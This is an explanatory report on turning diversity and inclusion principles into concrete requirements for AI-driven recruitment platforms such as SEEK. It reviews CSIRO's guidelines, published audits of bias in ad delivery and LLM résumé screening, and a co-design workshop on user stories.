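# Putting diversity and inclusion principles into practice in AI-driven online recruitment

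## What diversity and inclusion principles ask of a recruitment platform

A recruitment platform is an online service that connects job seekers with employers through advertisements, search, recommendations and screening tools. Most of these functions now use artificial intelligence. SEEK, a Melbourne company that operates in Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia, has dozens of AI services, according to the company's *Responsible AI*. The job site Indeed, which works with OpenAI on some of its products, told OpenAI that it has more than 100 AI-powered features. AI appeals to employers largely because few of them want to read large numbers of applications in the order they arrived. The average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023).

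SEEK and Indeed have both published principles for this software. SEEK has worked from a set since 2019 and puts "Fair Opportunity" first in the current version, while Indeed lists "Center fairness" among its five. Few people would object to either principle, but they are hard to apply, because a product team has to decide what a fair ordering of 100 applicants would look like, how to check it, and who has to fix it if the check fails. Operationalising a principle means settling those questions by turning it into specific requirements, measurements, decisions and duties. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where SEEK's staff tried to do this with researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, starting from CSIRO's own guidelines.

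### From advertisement to decision

Suppose a freight company in Brisbane needs a payroll officer. Its HR manager enters the job title, location, work type and company name into SEEK, and a generative model drafts the advertisement, as described in SEEK's *Find the right talent with AI-powered search and match*. Indeed has a similar generator and leaves the final wording to the employer. Before posting on SEEK, she also sees an estimate of how many "high-fit" applications to expect, which should help her choose how much to spend, according to SEEK's *Advanced AI helping you focus on quality, not volume*.

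SEEK targets the advertisement at job seekers whom its model rates as a high fit, and also emails it to them if it is a premium advertisement. They may also find the vacancy in a personalised feed, which SEEK fills using their profiles and their earlier searches and applications. SEEK has added AI-written bullet points to the feed on why a job might suit the reader. Job seekers can also search in ordinary sentences, such as a request for a job in the city centre with flexible hours. SEEK says it works to ensure that every job seeker can see and apply for every job, so a payroll clerk whom the model rates as a poor fit can still find this one. But she has to search for it, and she is unlikely to know that SEEK promoted it to other people.

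When a job seeker opens the advertisement, she may see a badge indicating that she might be a strong applicant. SEEK bases the badge on the advertisement, her default CV and her profile, and intends it to give people the confidence to apply. Employers never see it. SEEK's staff had to explain this to Esther, a retail worker who complained on the company's New Zealand forum about getting the badge and then a rejection.

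The application may include screening questions, which SEEK's software suggests and the employer selects. According to SEEK's *Discover the right talent, right away*, the employer can make some requirements compulsory and have the software move anyone who doesn't meet one to "Not suitable". Notifications go out after 48 hours. On Indeed, an AI system can hold a screening conversation with applicants right after they apply.

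The HR manager then opens a list that SEEK has already sorted, with high-fit applicants at the top and an AI-written summary of why each of them suits the role. SEEK trained the model on millions of real shortlisting decisions, and "fit" is the likelihood that an employer will shortlist this person for this advertisement. It doesn't measure how well she would run the payroll. SEEK reports that employers are three times more likely to shortlist high-fit candidates, which is evidence that the model predicts shortlisting but doesn't show that the decisions it learned from were good.

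Amazon ran into this danger with an experimental tool, begun in 2014, that gave applicants one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*). Bano and colleagues recount that the company trained the tool on ten years of résumés, many of them from men, and abandoned it after discovering that it was biased against women.

People do most of the work from the shortlist onward, though an AI interviewer may now question referees. SEEK says that its services make no final decision to shortlist, interview or hire anyone, and that employers can access every application. Both statements can be true while the software still determines much of the outcome. The HR manager who made a payroll certificate compulsory made that decision only once, before seeing any applicants. If she finds eight good people among the first twenty, she may never look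 at the sixtieth.

Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, selection, and the evaluation of people after they start work. Decisions at each stage generate data that influence the others. For example, dismissing an employee shortens her recorded tenure, and sourcing and screening models often try to predict tenure. SEEK says its models learn continuously from searches, applications and career moves. If a group of applicants seldom appears near the top of the list, employers will probably shortlist fewer of them, and the next round of training data will reflect that.

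### Diversity, inclusion, fairness and equity

People in the industry use diversity, inclusion, equity and fairness almost interchangeably. In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter that contains the CSIRO guidelines, Zowghi and da Rimini (2023) define diversity as the representation of differences in people's attributes within a group or society. They define inclusion as actively involving and representing the most relevant people with diverse attributes, meaning those who affect an AI system or are affected by it. They deliberately leave equity and AI fairness out of scope. Bano and colleagues define both in the workshop paper. Equity gives everyone equal access to opportunities whatever their background, and fairness aims to remove harmful bias and evaluate everyone consistently.

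Some invented numbers for the payroll vacancy show how diversity and fairness can conflict. Suppose 24 women and 8 men who apply meet the requirements, and the employer shortlists four of each. The list is as diverse by sex as possible, but half of the qualified men get a place, compared with a sixth of the qualified women. It therefore fails a common test of fairness called equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in every group to have the same chance of selection. A list of six women and two men would pass, because a quarter of each group would get a place, but it would look less balanced.

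Neither list is equitable if a blind payroll officer gave up halfway through the application form because it does not work with a screen reader. She is not among the 32 qualified applicants, so comparing them will not reveal that she was excluded. The platform also failed at inclusion if the team built the form without asking blind job seekers to try it.

Diversity also depends on which attribute you count. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) gives the example of four Nobel laureates who were picked to vary widely in age but were all men. For such reasons, Mitchell, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, treat diversity and inclusion as additions to fairness and give them their own measures.

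Inclusion is the hardest of the four to define. In CSIRO's definition, it concerns who takes part in making and governing a system. In recruitment, people often use it to mean whom the system lets through. Bano and colleagues use the word this way when they write that inclusion means AI evaluating candidates from diverse backgrounds fairly. A platform could be inclusive in either sense without the other. For example, it could consult disabled job seekers at length and still rank them low.

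### The CSIRO guidelines

Zowghi and da Rimini drew their guidelines from academic reviews, government and industry reports, and conversations with specialists. They define diversity and inclusion in AI as involving people with diverse attributes and perspectives in the data, process, system and governance of AI. These attributes include those covered by Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, such as race, sex, language and religion, those protected by Australian federal law, such as age and disability, and combinations of all these.

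The guidelines fall under five pillars: humans, data, process, system and governance. On a job platform, the humans are job seekers, employers and the staff who build the product. The data are CVs, clicks and past shortlisting decisions. Process runs from the first idea for a feature to monitoring after launch. The system is the badge or ranked list in use. Governance covers the rules, risk reviews and responsibilities around all of these. There are 47 numbered guidelines, 18 of them under process, and CSIRO's *Defining diversity and inclusion in AI* suggests which job roles should take responsibility for each guideline.

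One guideline under the humans pillar reads "Implement inclusive and transparent feedback mechanisms for stakeholders". SEEK already has a feedback mechanism, a contact form that its staff pointed Esther to in case the badge was a bad fit. Zowghi and da Rimini also want the channel to be equally accessible to everyone, safe, anonymous, and open to the company's own employees. They want the company to use complaints to inform its updates and to tell people what it did.

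One of the data principles is that "Training data sets should be demographically representative" of the communities that the system will affect. SEEK could assemble a set of past applications with every group in its proper proportion, but a ranking model would still learn from shortlisting decisions that reflect any preferences the employers had. Representative data can prevent a group from having too few examples, but they don't correct for employers having rejected many of its applicants.

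The last process guideline is "Collect demographic data from users to assist in bias monitoring", with age and gender identity as examples. A platform that followed it would have to ask job seekers personal questions, and some would refuse. Elsewhere in the chapter, Zowghi and da Rimini acknowledge that people may not feel comfortable disclosing their sexuality or religion, and they recommend opt-outs. They do not say how many users can refuse before the monitoring stops being informative.

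### Why principles do not implement themselves

A product team could accept all three of these guidelines and still not know what to build. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, thinks this is usually the case with AI principles, for three reasons. The principles are meaningless, because words like "fairness" have no agreed definition and a company can choose one that suits a product it has already designed. They are isolated, because the education and industry of the engineers who receive them largely ignore ethics. They are also toothless, because companies face no consequences for breaking them. Munn adds that the principles do harm by taking money and people away from more effective work, such as auditing.

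Some of the evidence for this is experimental. In a study that Munn cites, McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. Other researchers interviewed staff at five companies developing AI, who all said that ethics was important but that their development practices took no account of it. This evidence is weaker than Munn's title suggests. Five companies is a small sample, and the experiment shows only that reminding developers of a general code changes little. A specific requirement, with a deadline and someone responsible for it, might have more effect.

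Lundgren replied that AI ethics is better understood as a matter of trade-offs. *AI for All* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023) summarises this view as holding that guidelines can direct action even while people disagree over concepts, provided they require people to make explicit choices and communicate them. Guideline writers can build on existing frameworks, focus on what people already agree about, and set clear requirements for data protection and fairness measures.

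In the invented payroll example, 24 women and 8 men are qualified, so a shortlist of eight cannot have equal numbers of each sex and also give every qualified person an equal chance, however fairness is defined. A platform could choose equal chances, write down why, and tell employers and job seekers about the choice. Someone could then test whether the product follows it.

This is a fairly good answer to the criticism that the principles are meaningless, but a much weaker answer to the criticism that they can't be enforced. A company can publish a trade-off and quietly drop it when revenue suffers, unless a regulator, a customer or a senior manager has the power to object.

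Bano and colleagues accept Munn's criticism and try to do what Lundgren recommends. They found the existing diversity and inclusion guidelines circular, too detailed about certain attributes and techniques, not detailed enough elsewhere, and absolutist in ways that ignore limits on resources. The CSIRO chapter, which Zowghi co-wrote, has some of these faults too. Its advice to design models "with diversity and inclusion in mind" includes setting up metrics that capture diversity and inclusion, but it doesn't name any. Another guideline discusses labelling faces by beard, makeup and dress instead of gender, which doesn't help with ranking CVs.

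The chapter is most absolute when it calls for data science teams as diverse as the populations their systems will affect. A team of ten cannot be as diverse as the populations of Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia. But the chapter also concedes that eliminating all risk of bias is arguably impossible, and it recommends putting resources into the most material risks first.

*AI for All* counts a requirement as usable only if the role, process or artefact it concerns is within the project owner's responsibility and control. For a job platform, this excludes CSIRO's call for governments to build AI skills from the earliest years of education, as well as any requirement about whom employers finally hire. A platform can abuse this test by defining its control to suit itself. For example, the HR manager made the payroll certificate compulsory, but SEEK built the function that moved people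 to "Not suitable". Even on a narrow reading, SEEK controls how its model words the advertisement, who receives the recommendation, how the list is ordered, and whether a blind applicant can complete the form.

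## Choosing which features to review first

A platform can't review everything it controls at once. SEEK has dozens of AI services, and the CSIRO chapter has 47 guidelines. Assuming 40 services for illustration, there would be 1,880 combinations to consider, many of which take substantial work. For example, Bano and colleagues brought in four experts to turn diversity themes into requirements for a face recognition system and a voice recognition system. The experts' knowledge covered gender, age, race, nationality, language and religion, but not disability. They had to write user stories, which are one-sentence requirements that specify who wants what from a system and why. The researchers found it challenging and time-consuming to engage people with the right attributes and expertise, and tested whether GPT-4 could write comparable stories.

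A team should prioritize features according to how many people each one affects, how much it affects their access to a job, whether they can notice and contest the result, and how strong the evidence of harm is. The ranked list of applicants that employers read from the top, for example, should get more attention than the software that completes job titles in a search box.

### Applying the criteria

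The count of people a feature affects should include those who got nothing from it. A platform's logs record who received an advertisement for a payroll job, but the qualified clerks who didn't receive it have the most reason to complain. Ranking problems by total users affected can also overlook small groups. A form that doesn't work with a screen reader will rank near the bottom because it affects few applicants overall, even though it may stop nearly every blind applicant.

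A feature's effect on access depends mostly on whether the person has another way to reach the job. A clerk who misses an email about a vacancy can still search for it. But if she applies and the software ranks her sixtieth, she can't make the HR manager read that far down the list.

People can contest only what they notice. Esther complained to SEEK because she could see both the badge and the rejection, but someone who never saw an advertisement doesn't know there is anything to complain about. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020) worry that bias inside opaque software may go unchallenged in Britain, whereas unions, regulators and litigants can at least sometimes see and fight bias in traditional hiring.

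Measurements from software in real use deserve the most weight, followed by experiments on similar software. But most audits of language models cover race and sex, so there is less evidence about other characteristics. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a meta-analysis of nearly all the experiments with fictitious applications published between 2005 and 2020. It found discrimination against disabled and older candidates at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. A platform that took a lack of audits as a sign of safety would therefore neglect disabled and older candidates, who are among those employers treat worst.

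The team can sensibly order features by reach, effect and visibility, then use the evidence of harm to break ties and choose the first step for each feature. Where researchers have documented the harm well, the team can start designing a remedy. Where nobody has studied it, the team should start with a quick measurement. Adding up scores out of five works less well, because a feature that completely excludes a small group could rank low just because it affects few users.

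### Advertisement delivery

An employer can aim a job advertisement at everyone and still reach mostly one sex. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that more men than women saw a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so an algorithm designed to keep costs down showed the advertisement to more men. In the same year, Ali and colleagues bought a range of job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting and found that the sex and race of the audience varied sharply from job to job.

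The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes the method in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Global Witness took real vacancies from Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, paid Facebook to publish them, and after about a week looked at who had seen them. Men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

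If Facebook had more male than female users, that could explain the result for mechanics, but not the one for teachers as well. The advertisers could not have requested these results either, since Facebook's owner, Meta, says it does not let them target job advertisements by gender. The delivery algorithm learns from what users click on, and Meta acknowledged that the algorithm's data can include gender.

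On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Research by Global Witness created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta also had a duty of care to monitor and neutralise stereotyping by its algorithm, and did not show that it had done either. However, Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that the Institute found no age discrimination, although Global Witness had seen advertisements going to some age groups more than others. Meta maintained throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

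France's Defender of Rights also found indirect sex discrimination on October 10, 2025, and gave Meta three months to say how it would address it, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

Facebook is not a recruitment platform, so this evidence only partly applies to SEEK. People visit SEEK to look for work, and they can search for jobs that nobody promoted to them. SEEK also targets advertisements by predicted fit. But its models learn from past searches and applications, as Facebook's learn from clicks. If few women have applied for mechanics' jobs, a model trained on that history may promote fewer of those jobs to other women.

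### Job recommendations and badges

Researchers know much less about personalised job recommendations. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues mention work showing that a recommendation engine may rank men higher for some job titles even if it doesn't discriminate against women in general.

Keita and colleagues provide newer but less direct evidence. They had language models suggest ten jobs for each version of a résumé, one male and one female. With GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter role, the top five suggestions for the two versions typically had only two or three jobs in common. Some of that difference is probably noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Across the models, men's lists tilted only slightly towards management. A real feed also draws on the person's earlier searches and applications, which this experiment did not include.

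No one appears to have published an audit of a badge like SEEK's. The nearest evidence concerns the wording of job advertisements. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues note that masculine language can discourage women from applying. If wording can do that, the lack of an encouraging badge might too, at least for someone who has learned to expect one. This is a guess, though, and no one seems to have measured the effect.

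### Screening and ranking applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of screening software in real use, examines game-based assessments rather than résumé screening. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended those who played like the employer's current staff.

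The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and the overall ratio is well above that. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The games contained no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, which is the main weakness of the data.

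The study also shows that when many employers rely on one supplier, some applicants can be rejected from every job they apply for. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A platform that uses one model to sort applicants for all its employers may create the same problem.

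Employers also increasingly screen résumés with large language models. Researchers usually test these models with matched résumés that differ only in a name or another sign of identity. Keita and colleagues summarise several of these tests, which have produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. The models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, and in the rest they favoured men's names or showed no clear difference. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher and Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to the prompt and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

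These studies used different methods, so the models may not have changed as much as the results suggest. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by running the same test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They based the test on a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. In each of 24,024 pairs, the candidates had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen.

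Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. This is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap the economists found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

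The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, one by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

In an audit also published in 2026, Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men. They produced 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary while acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. Men got the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by about 1% to 3%. The versions differed in description as well as name. For example, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and Mr. Ryan Allen a "technical" one. When the researchers gave both the same description, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate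 in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert.

### Why the bias changes direction

One reason is that developers train their models differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White candidates found in its training text, and that developers overcorrected in later models and have come closer to neutral in the newest ones. This fits their data, but they tested only one model from 2023 and could not observe how any developer trained its models. Model size may also matter, since the smaller of two Llama models from Meta had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger one had almost none.

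Changing the prompt can change the result even when the model stays the same. In a 2024 study by An and colleagues, acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when the prompt included realistic context. A vendor's result from a short test prompt might therefore not hold once an employer adds its own instructions.

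Gender bias in screening also depends on the job. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 covered 98 occupations and six models. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones. These gaps largely cancel out in the average, but an advantage for women in childcare doesn't help a woman applying for an engineering job.

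Finally, a model can favour different people depending on the task. In the test by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose women for a phone screen more often than men, but in the test by Keita and colleagues, a DeepSeek model, perhaps a different version, estimated higher salaries for men. A woman could easily get an interview and then a lower offer than a man would in the same hiring process.

A platform therefore cannot learn from published audits which group its own software favours. It has good reason to test the exact model and prompt it uses on real job categories, and to repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. Gao and colleagues gave the models the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy, but not the full advertisement. SEEK's ranking model differs even more from the models they tested, because SEEK trained it on past shortlisting decisions.

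### Models that favour their own writing

A language model can also treat applicants unequally because of who wrote their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in wide use. They had several models write a new opening summary of typical length for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Then they showed each model its own summary and the human one, in random order, and asked which was stronger.

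After adjusting for writing quality, Xu and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. For four other large models, the gap was between 67 and 82 points. The adjustment relies on features such as length, tone and vocabulary, which can't capture everything that makes a summary good. But 18 people also compared some of the pairs for the study, and the models often chose their own summary even when the human judges thought the other was better.

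The preference was weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own writing with another model's. GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model picked four of the ten. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants would use a mixture of tools, so matching the employer's model might give them a smaller advantage. The few who still write their own résumés could be worse off, because more of their competitors would have model-written ones.

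Products on the market show some evidence of this. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two AI recruitment platforms, which gave generic AI-written CVs higher scores than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. The platforms also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

The writing tool that someone uses is not a protected attribute, so an audit by race or sex could miss the problem. It still affects diversity if people with less money or weaker English have less access to the right tool. Using one can also have a hidden drawback. In the *Proceedings* study, a classifier identified the gender that researchers had assigned to a model-written résumé 81% of the time, even after they removed direct references to gender, according to Bot Mutiny. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección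 reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes biases that build up from CV writing through preselection. A woman might therefore benefit from using the same model as the employer, but its wording could also reveal her gender.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the résumé reduced its bias from 82% to 61%, and the same instruction reduced a large Llama model's bias from 79% to 30%. Putting GPT-4o on a panel with two much smaller models and taking the majority vote reduced the bias to 30%. A platform would have to check that the panel still picks good candidates, since two weak models can outvote a strong one.

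### An order for four features

The table applies the criteria to a job platform like SEEK, where people can search for any vacancy and employers can open any application.

| Order | Feature | People affected | Effect on access to the job | Can they notice and contest it? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Résumé ranking | All applicants | Large | Hardly: they see only the outcome | Strong, but the direction varies |
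| 2 | Advertisement delivery | Everyone who might have applied | Moderate | No | Strong, but from Facebook |
| 3 | Job recommendations | Everyone with a personalised feed | Moderate | Partly: they see only their own feed | Thin |
| 4 | Badge for applicants | People who open an advertisement | Probably small | Partly: they may not know that others got one | No published audit |

Résumé ranking should be reviewed first because applicants cannot avoid it. A payroll clerk who never receives an advertisement may find it in a search, but once she applies, her chances depend partly on how far down the ranking the employer reads. There are also good reasons to start with advertisement delivery. It affects more people than résumé ranking does, they have no way of noticing, and two equality bodies have already ruled against Facebook. Ranking also matters less when employers have fewer applications,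 because they read further down the list. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time in such cases. Advertisement delivery should therefore probably come first on a platform where most vacancies attract only a dozen applicants.

Job recommendations are similar to advertisement delivery on every criterion except evidence, and the two features may share a model. If they do, the team should test both at the same time. Otherwise, it could start by comparing the jobs recommended to men and women with similar experience, and review recommendations earlier if those jobs differ in pay or seniority.

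The badge comes last because employers never see it and anyone can apply without it. It would move up if a trial showed that people who don't get a badge often give up on jobs they could have done. A team should also rank features that aren't in this table. An AI interviewer, for example, might rank near the top because speech recognition makes more errors with some groups of speakers.

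## Turning guidelines into requirements for one feature

Once a team has chosen a feature to review, it has to turn the general guidelines into requirements that engineers can build and test. CSIRO and SEEK tried this in a co-design workshop, where researchers and the people who build or use a product work out requirements together. They described two features, related them to the guidelines' five pillars, wrote user stories about the people affected, and voted on the stories. Afterwards the researchers matched the stories to individual guidelines.

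The workshop took place at SEEK's head office in Melbourne. Bano and colleagues report that the participants were SEEK employees, including product owners, data scientists and AI governance specialists, who had worked on at least one of the two features.

### Describing the feature

The researchers and SEEK's Head of Responsible AI met before the workshop to choose two features. One was the Strong Applicant Badge, which tells job seekers that they may suit an advertised job. The other was a tool that summarises job advertisements. SEEK uses it to save recruiters time, but the wording of the summaries can influence who applies. Neither feature affects the order in which employers see applicants, which probably matters more to who gets hired. Participants therefore tried out the method on features where mistakes do less damage.

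A useful description covers what information a feature uses, what it produces, who sees the result and what they might do next. Writing this down can reveal problems before anyone writes a user story. For example, the badge draws on a job seeker's default CV. If she writes a new CV for each application but never updates the default one, the model would presumably judge her on the old one.

Relating the feature to the pillars makes the team look beyond the model. For the badge, the humans include people who never get one, whom a team could easily forget if it discussed only the model's accuracy. The data are the CVs and advertisements, the process includes testing before launch, and the system is the badge as it appears on the page. Governance includes deciding who can withdraw it.

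*When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes workshops on equity in hiring software that included a "Question Zero": does this task need AI at all? This question is easy to skip when the feature already exists, as both of SEEK's did. One alternative to the badge would be to list the job's requirements next to the matching parts of the job seeker's profile.

### The user story template

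Software teams often write user stories in the form "As a [type of user], I want [an action] so that [a benefit]". In *AI for All*, Bano and colleagues adapted this form to diversity and inclusion. The writer states an attribute of the user, names a part of the system, and says how that part should behave and why. An invented example for the badge is "As a nurse who trained in Manila, I want the badge to count my overseas experience so that I don't overlook jobs I could do."

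To develop the template, Bano and colleagues collected 45 challenges from 48 academic papers published between 2017 and 2022, and 46 guidelines from reports and other published sources. Merging those that overlapped left 23 themes, such as assessing accessibility and considering trade-offs in design. They also converted the pillars into things a story can mention. Humans became roles, such as developers, users and other people the system affects. Data and system became artifacts, and the remaining two pillars became processes. A writer who runs out of ideas can consider what each role might want from each artifact or process.

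A valid story must refer to a protected attribute, in either the role or the system's behaviour, and concern something the project owner controls. The group with that attribute doesn't have to be disadvantaged, because Bano and colleagues also want majority views included. They let law, company policy, social expectations or personal values determine which attributes are protected, so the attribute rule is less strict than it seems.

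Bano and colleagues brought in four experts, who used this template to write stories for a face recognition system that controlled an office door and a voice recognition system that assisted medical staff. Some of their stories are specific enough to build from. A woman in a niqab wants the door to recognise her from her eyes alone, and a health professional with a stammer wants the software to follow instructions accurately. But in another story, a chief executive wants reports on the hours employees spend off site. That story mentions no protected attribute, and the reports would help the company watch its staff but wouldn't help include anyone. Even experts using the template broke its rules, so someone needs to check the stories before a vote.

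### Stories written by language models

When Bano and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task, its stories for the face recognition system mostly concerned widely discussed attributes such as race, religion and age. The experts' stories also included a delivery worker carrying large boxes, a firefighter in heavy uniform, and a woman who does not want to uncover the burns on her face every time she enters. For the medical system, GPT-4's stories included visual cues for staff with hearing impairments, which the experts' published stories do not mention. Bano and colleagues concluded that people and models complement each other. But they compared the stories informally, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

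In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison with ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. They repeated an experiment in which 30 students interviewed a fictitious customer about software for a summer camp and then wrote user stories. In the repeat, 30 copies of each model conducted the interviews, and another copy played the customer, who had a reference set of 53 stories that the interviewers could not see.

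Stories from the two best models covered 96% of the reference set, compared with 53% for the students' stories. But the models' stories were much more repetitive. On average, about 99% of one student's stories had no close match among another student's, while the figure for copies of the same model ranged from 44% to 75%. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in wording, because the researchers measured similarity automatically. Still, a team looking for needs it hasn't thought of would probably learn more from asking 30 people than from running one model 30 times.

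The models' stories also met the researchers' quality criteria less often than those written by people, typically because the feature was vague or the reason unclear. Models did better at checking stories than at writing them. When given written criteria, the best model agreed with the human verdicts at least as closely as the human judges had agreed with one another.

Models can also misrepresent a group and make its members seem more alike than they are. Wang and Morgenstern (2024) found this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. For *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about AI-generated characters with Down syndrome, which designers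 can question as if they were users. Stereotypes could come from the training data, the tone of the replies or the design of the interface. They could also be flattering, such as the idea that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful.

A generated story can therefore suggest what to ask people, but it doesn't show that anyone has the need it describes. A blind applicant can tell the team which form field stopped her and, after they change it, whether the change worked.

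The researchers prepared AI-generated stories as a starting point for the SEEK workshop, and these may have influenced what the staff wrote. In one, a professional from an ethnic minority wants a "straightforward mechanism" to report insensitive language in summaries. A participant later wrote about a candidate of a minority race who wants a "straightforward way" to report suspicious advertisements. A facilitator could avoid this by asking people to write their own stories before showing them any examples.

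### The stories and the votes

Bano and colleagues published 15 of the stories that participants wrote about advertisement summaries, with each story's vote count. The table paraphrases nine of the stories.

| Person in the story | What the person wants | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | An accurate summary that encourages a diverse range of candidates to find out more | 6 |
| Job seeker | To personalise summaries and save time | 4 |
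| Person with a disability | Any information relevant to the disability, without reading the full advertisement | 3 |
| Non-native English speaker | To know whether "imperfect" English is acceptable | 3 |
| Responsible AI leader | A scalable way to identify when AI can write more inclusive advertisements than people | 3 |
| Immigrant | To know the visa conditions and skip unsuitable jobs | 2 |
| Person with undiagnosed ADHD | To know whether the job is suitable and allows adjustments | 2 |
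| Mother returning to work | To know whether the hours fit around school | 1 |
| Mature-age job seeker | To know whether the company and the job suit older workers | 1 |

The two most popular stories don't identify a group, although the template is meant to make writers do so. Four of the 15 stories have this fault, and they averaged 3.75 votes, compared with 1.8 for the other 11. Participants may have thought that general improvements would help more people, or they may have voted for what was most useful to the business. Group size doesn't fully explain the result, since there are many mothers returning to work and their story got one vote. A team could avoid the problem by removing stories that don't follow the template before the vote, and by asking the people described in the rest how much each change would matter to them.

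Several stories require information that the advertisement may not contain. If an employer never mentioned school hours, an accurate summary can't mention them either, and a model might make something up to meet the need of the mother in the story. SEEK could instead ask employers about flexible hours when they post a job. The story would then become a requirement for the posting form, and the summary would only have to repeat the employer's answer.

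Seven of the 15 stories also give no explicit reason, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. The non-native speaker might want to avoid wasting time on unsuitable jobs, in which case the summary should state the level of English required. But she might instead worry that employers will reject her over small mistakes in her application, and a better summary wouldn't help with that.

### Concerns and recommendations

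Participants discussing the badge said representative data on minority groups was hard to get. Collecting protected attributes during hiring is legally sensitive, and asking for them in separate research yields small, self-selected samples. Without this information, SEEK cannot properly measure whether the badge treats groups fairly. Participants also worried that unknown factors might influence the model, and that seeing or not seeing a badge could affect someone's decision to apply.

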